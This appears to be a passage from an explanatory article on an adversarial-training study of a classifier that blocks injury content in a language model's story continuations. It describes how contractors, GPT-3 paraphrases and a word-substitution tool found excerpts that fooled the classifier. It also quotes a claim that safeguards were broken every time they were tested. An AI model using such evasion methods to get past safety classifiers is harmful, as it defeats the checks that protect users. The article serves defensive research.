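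The researchers chose a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. A catastrophic failure was an injury that the classifier let through. The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then on about 19,000 more from three kinds of attack:

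- Contractors wrote excerpts that contained an injury but that the classifier rated as safe.
- GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI, paraphrased the successful excerpts, and the researchers kept the versions that still fooled the classifier.
- Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

This is adversarial training, which Go researchers later used to defend KataGo. Each version of the classifier trained on the same total number of excerpts, so that any improvement would come from the attacks and not extra data.

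| | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The classifier became about twice as hard to fool, but the ordinary test did not detect any improvement. Across the test's 100,033 excerpts, the best and worst versions of the classifier differed by a single missed injury. Two misses in that many excerpts would amount to about 2,000 in 100 million, far from the zero needed when any failure would be catastrophic. A contractor attacking the final classifier with the tool for a 40-hour week would still find about 90 failures, compared with about 185 for the original.

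Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the low failure rate to a very strict threshold. The classifier rejected any excerpt it scored above about 0.2% for injury, which meant also rejecting about a quarter of the harmless ones. This did little harm, because the first model could write another sentence, and human raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. The same approach wouldn't work for a driverless car in traffic, which can't reject a quarter of its sound decisions and try again.

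The remaining failures seemed less severe. The original classifier missed a line implying that a character had lost a hand, while the worst failure sampled from the final version only hinted that someone's father had died. But a single researcher rated the severity, using ten excerpts per classifier. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found more direct injuries than the contractors had, so the contractors' results probably made it look safer than it was.

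Ziegler and colleagues asked for stronger attacks, automated attackers and better ways to measure very low failure rates. Other researchers have since made progress on all three. For example, Tseng and colleagues built automated attackers for Go, and Jones and colleagues developed methods for estimating rare failures, as did Eshra and colleagues.

These methods make failures harder to cause and easier to find, but they don't show that a system will never fail. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that current technology would not get to "a lot of nines", meaning reliability such as 99.9999%. He also said that his team had broken through a model's safeguards every time it tested them. If he is right, developers who want to prevent a catastrophe will have to limit what a single decision can do, because they can't yet make wrong decisions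 rare enough.
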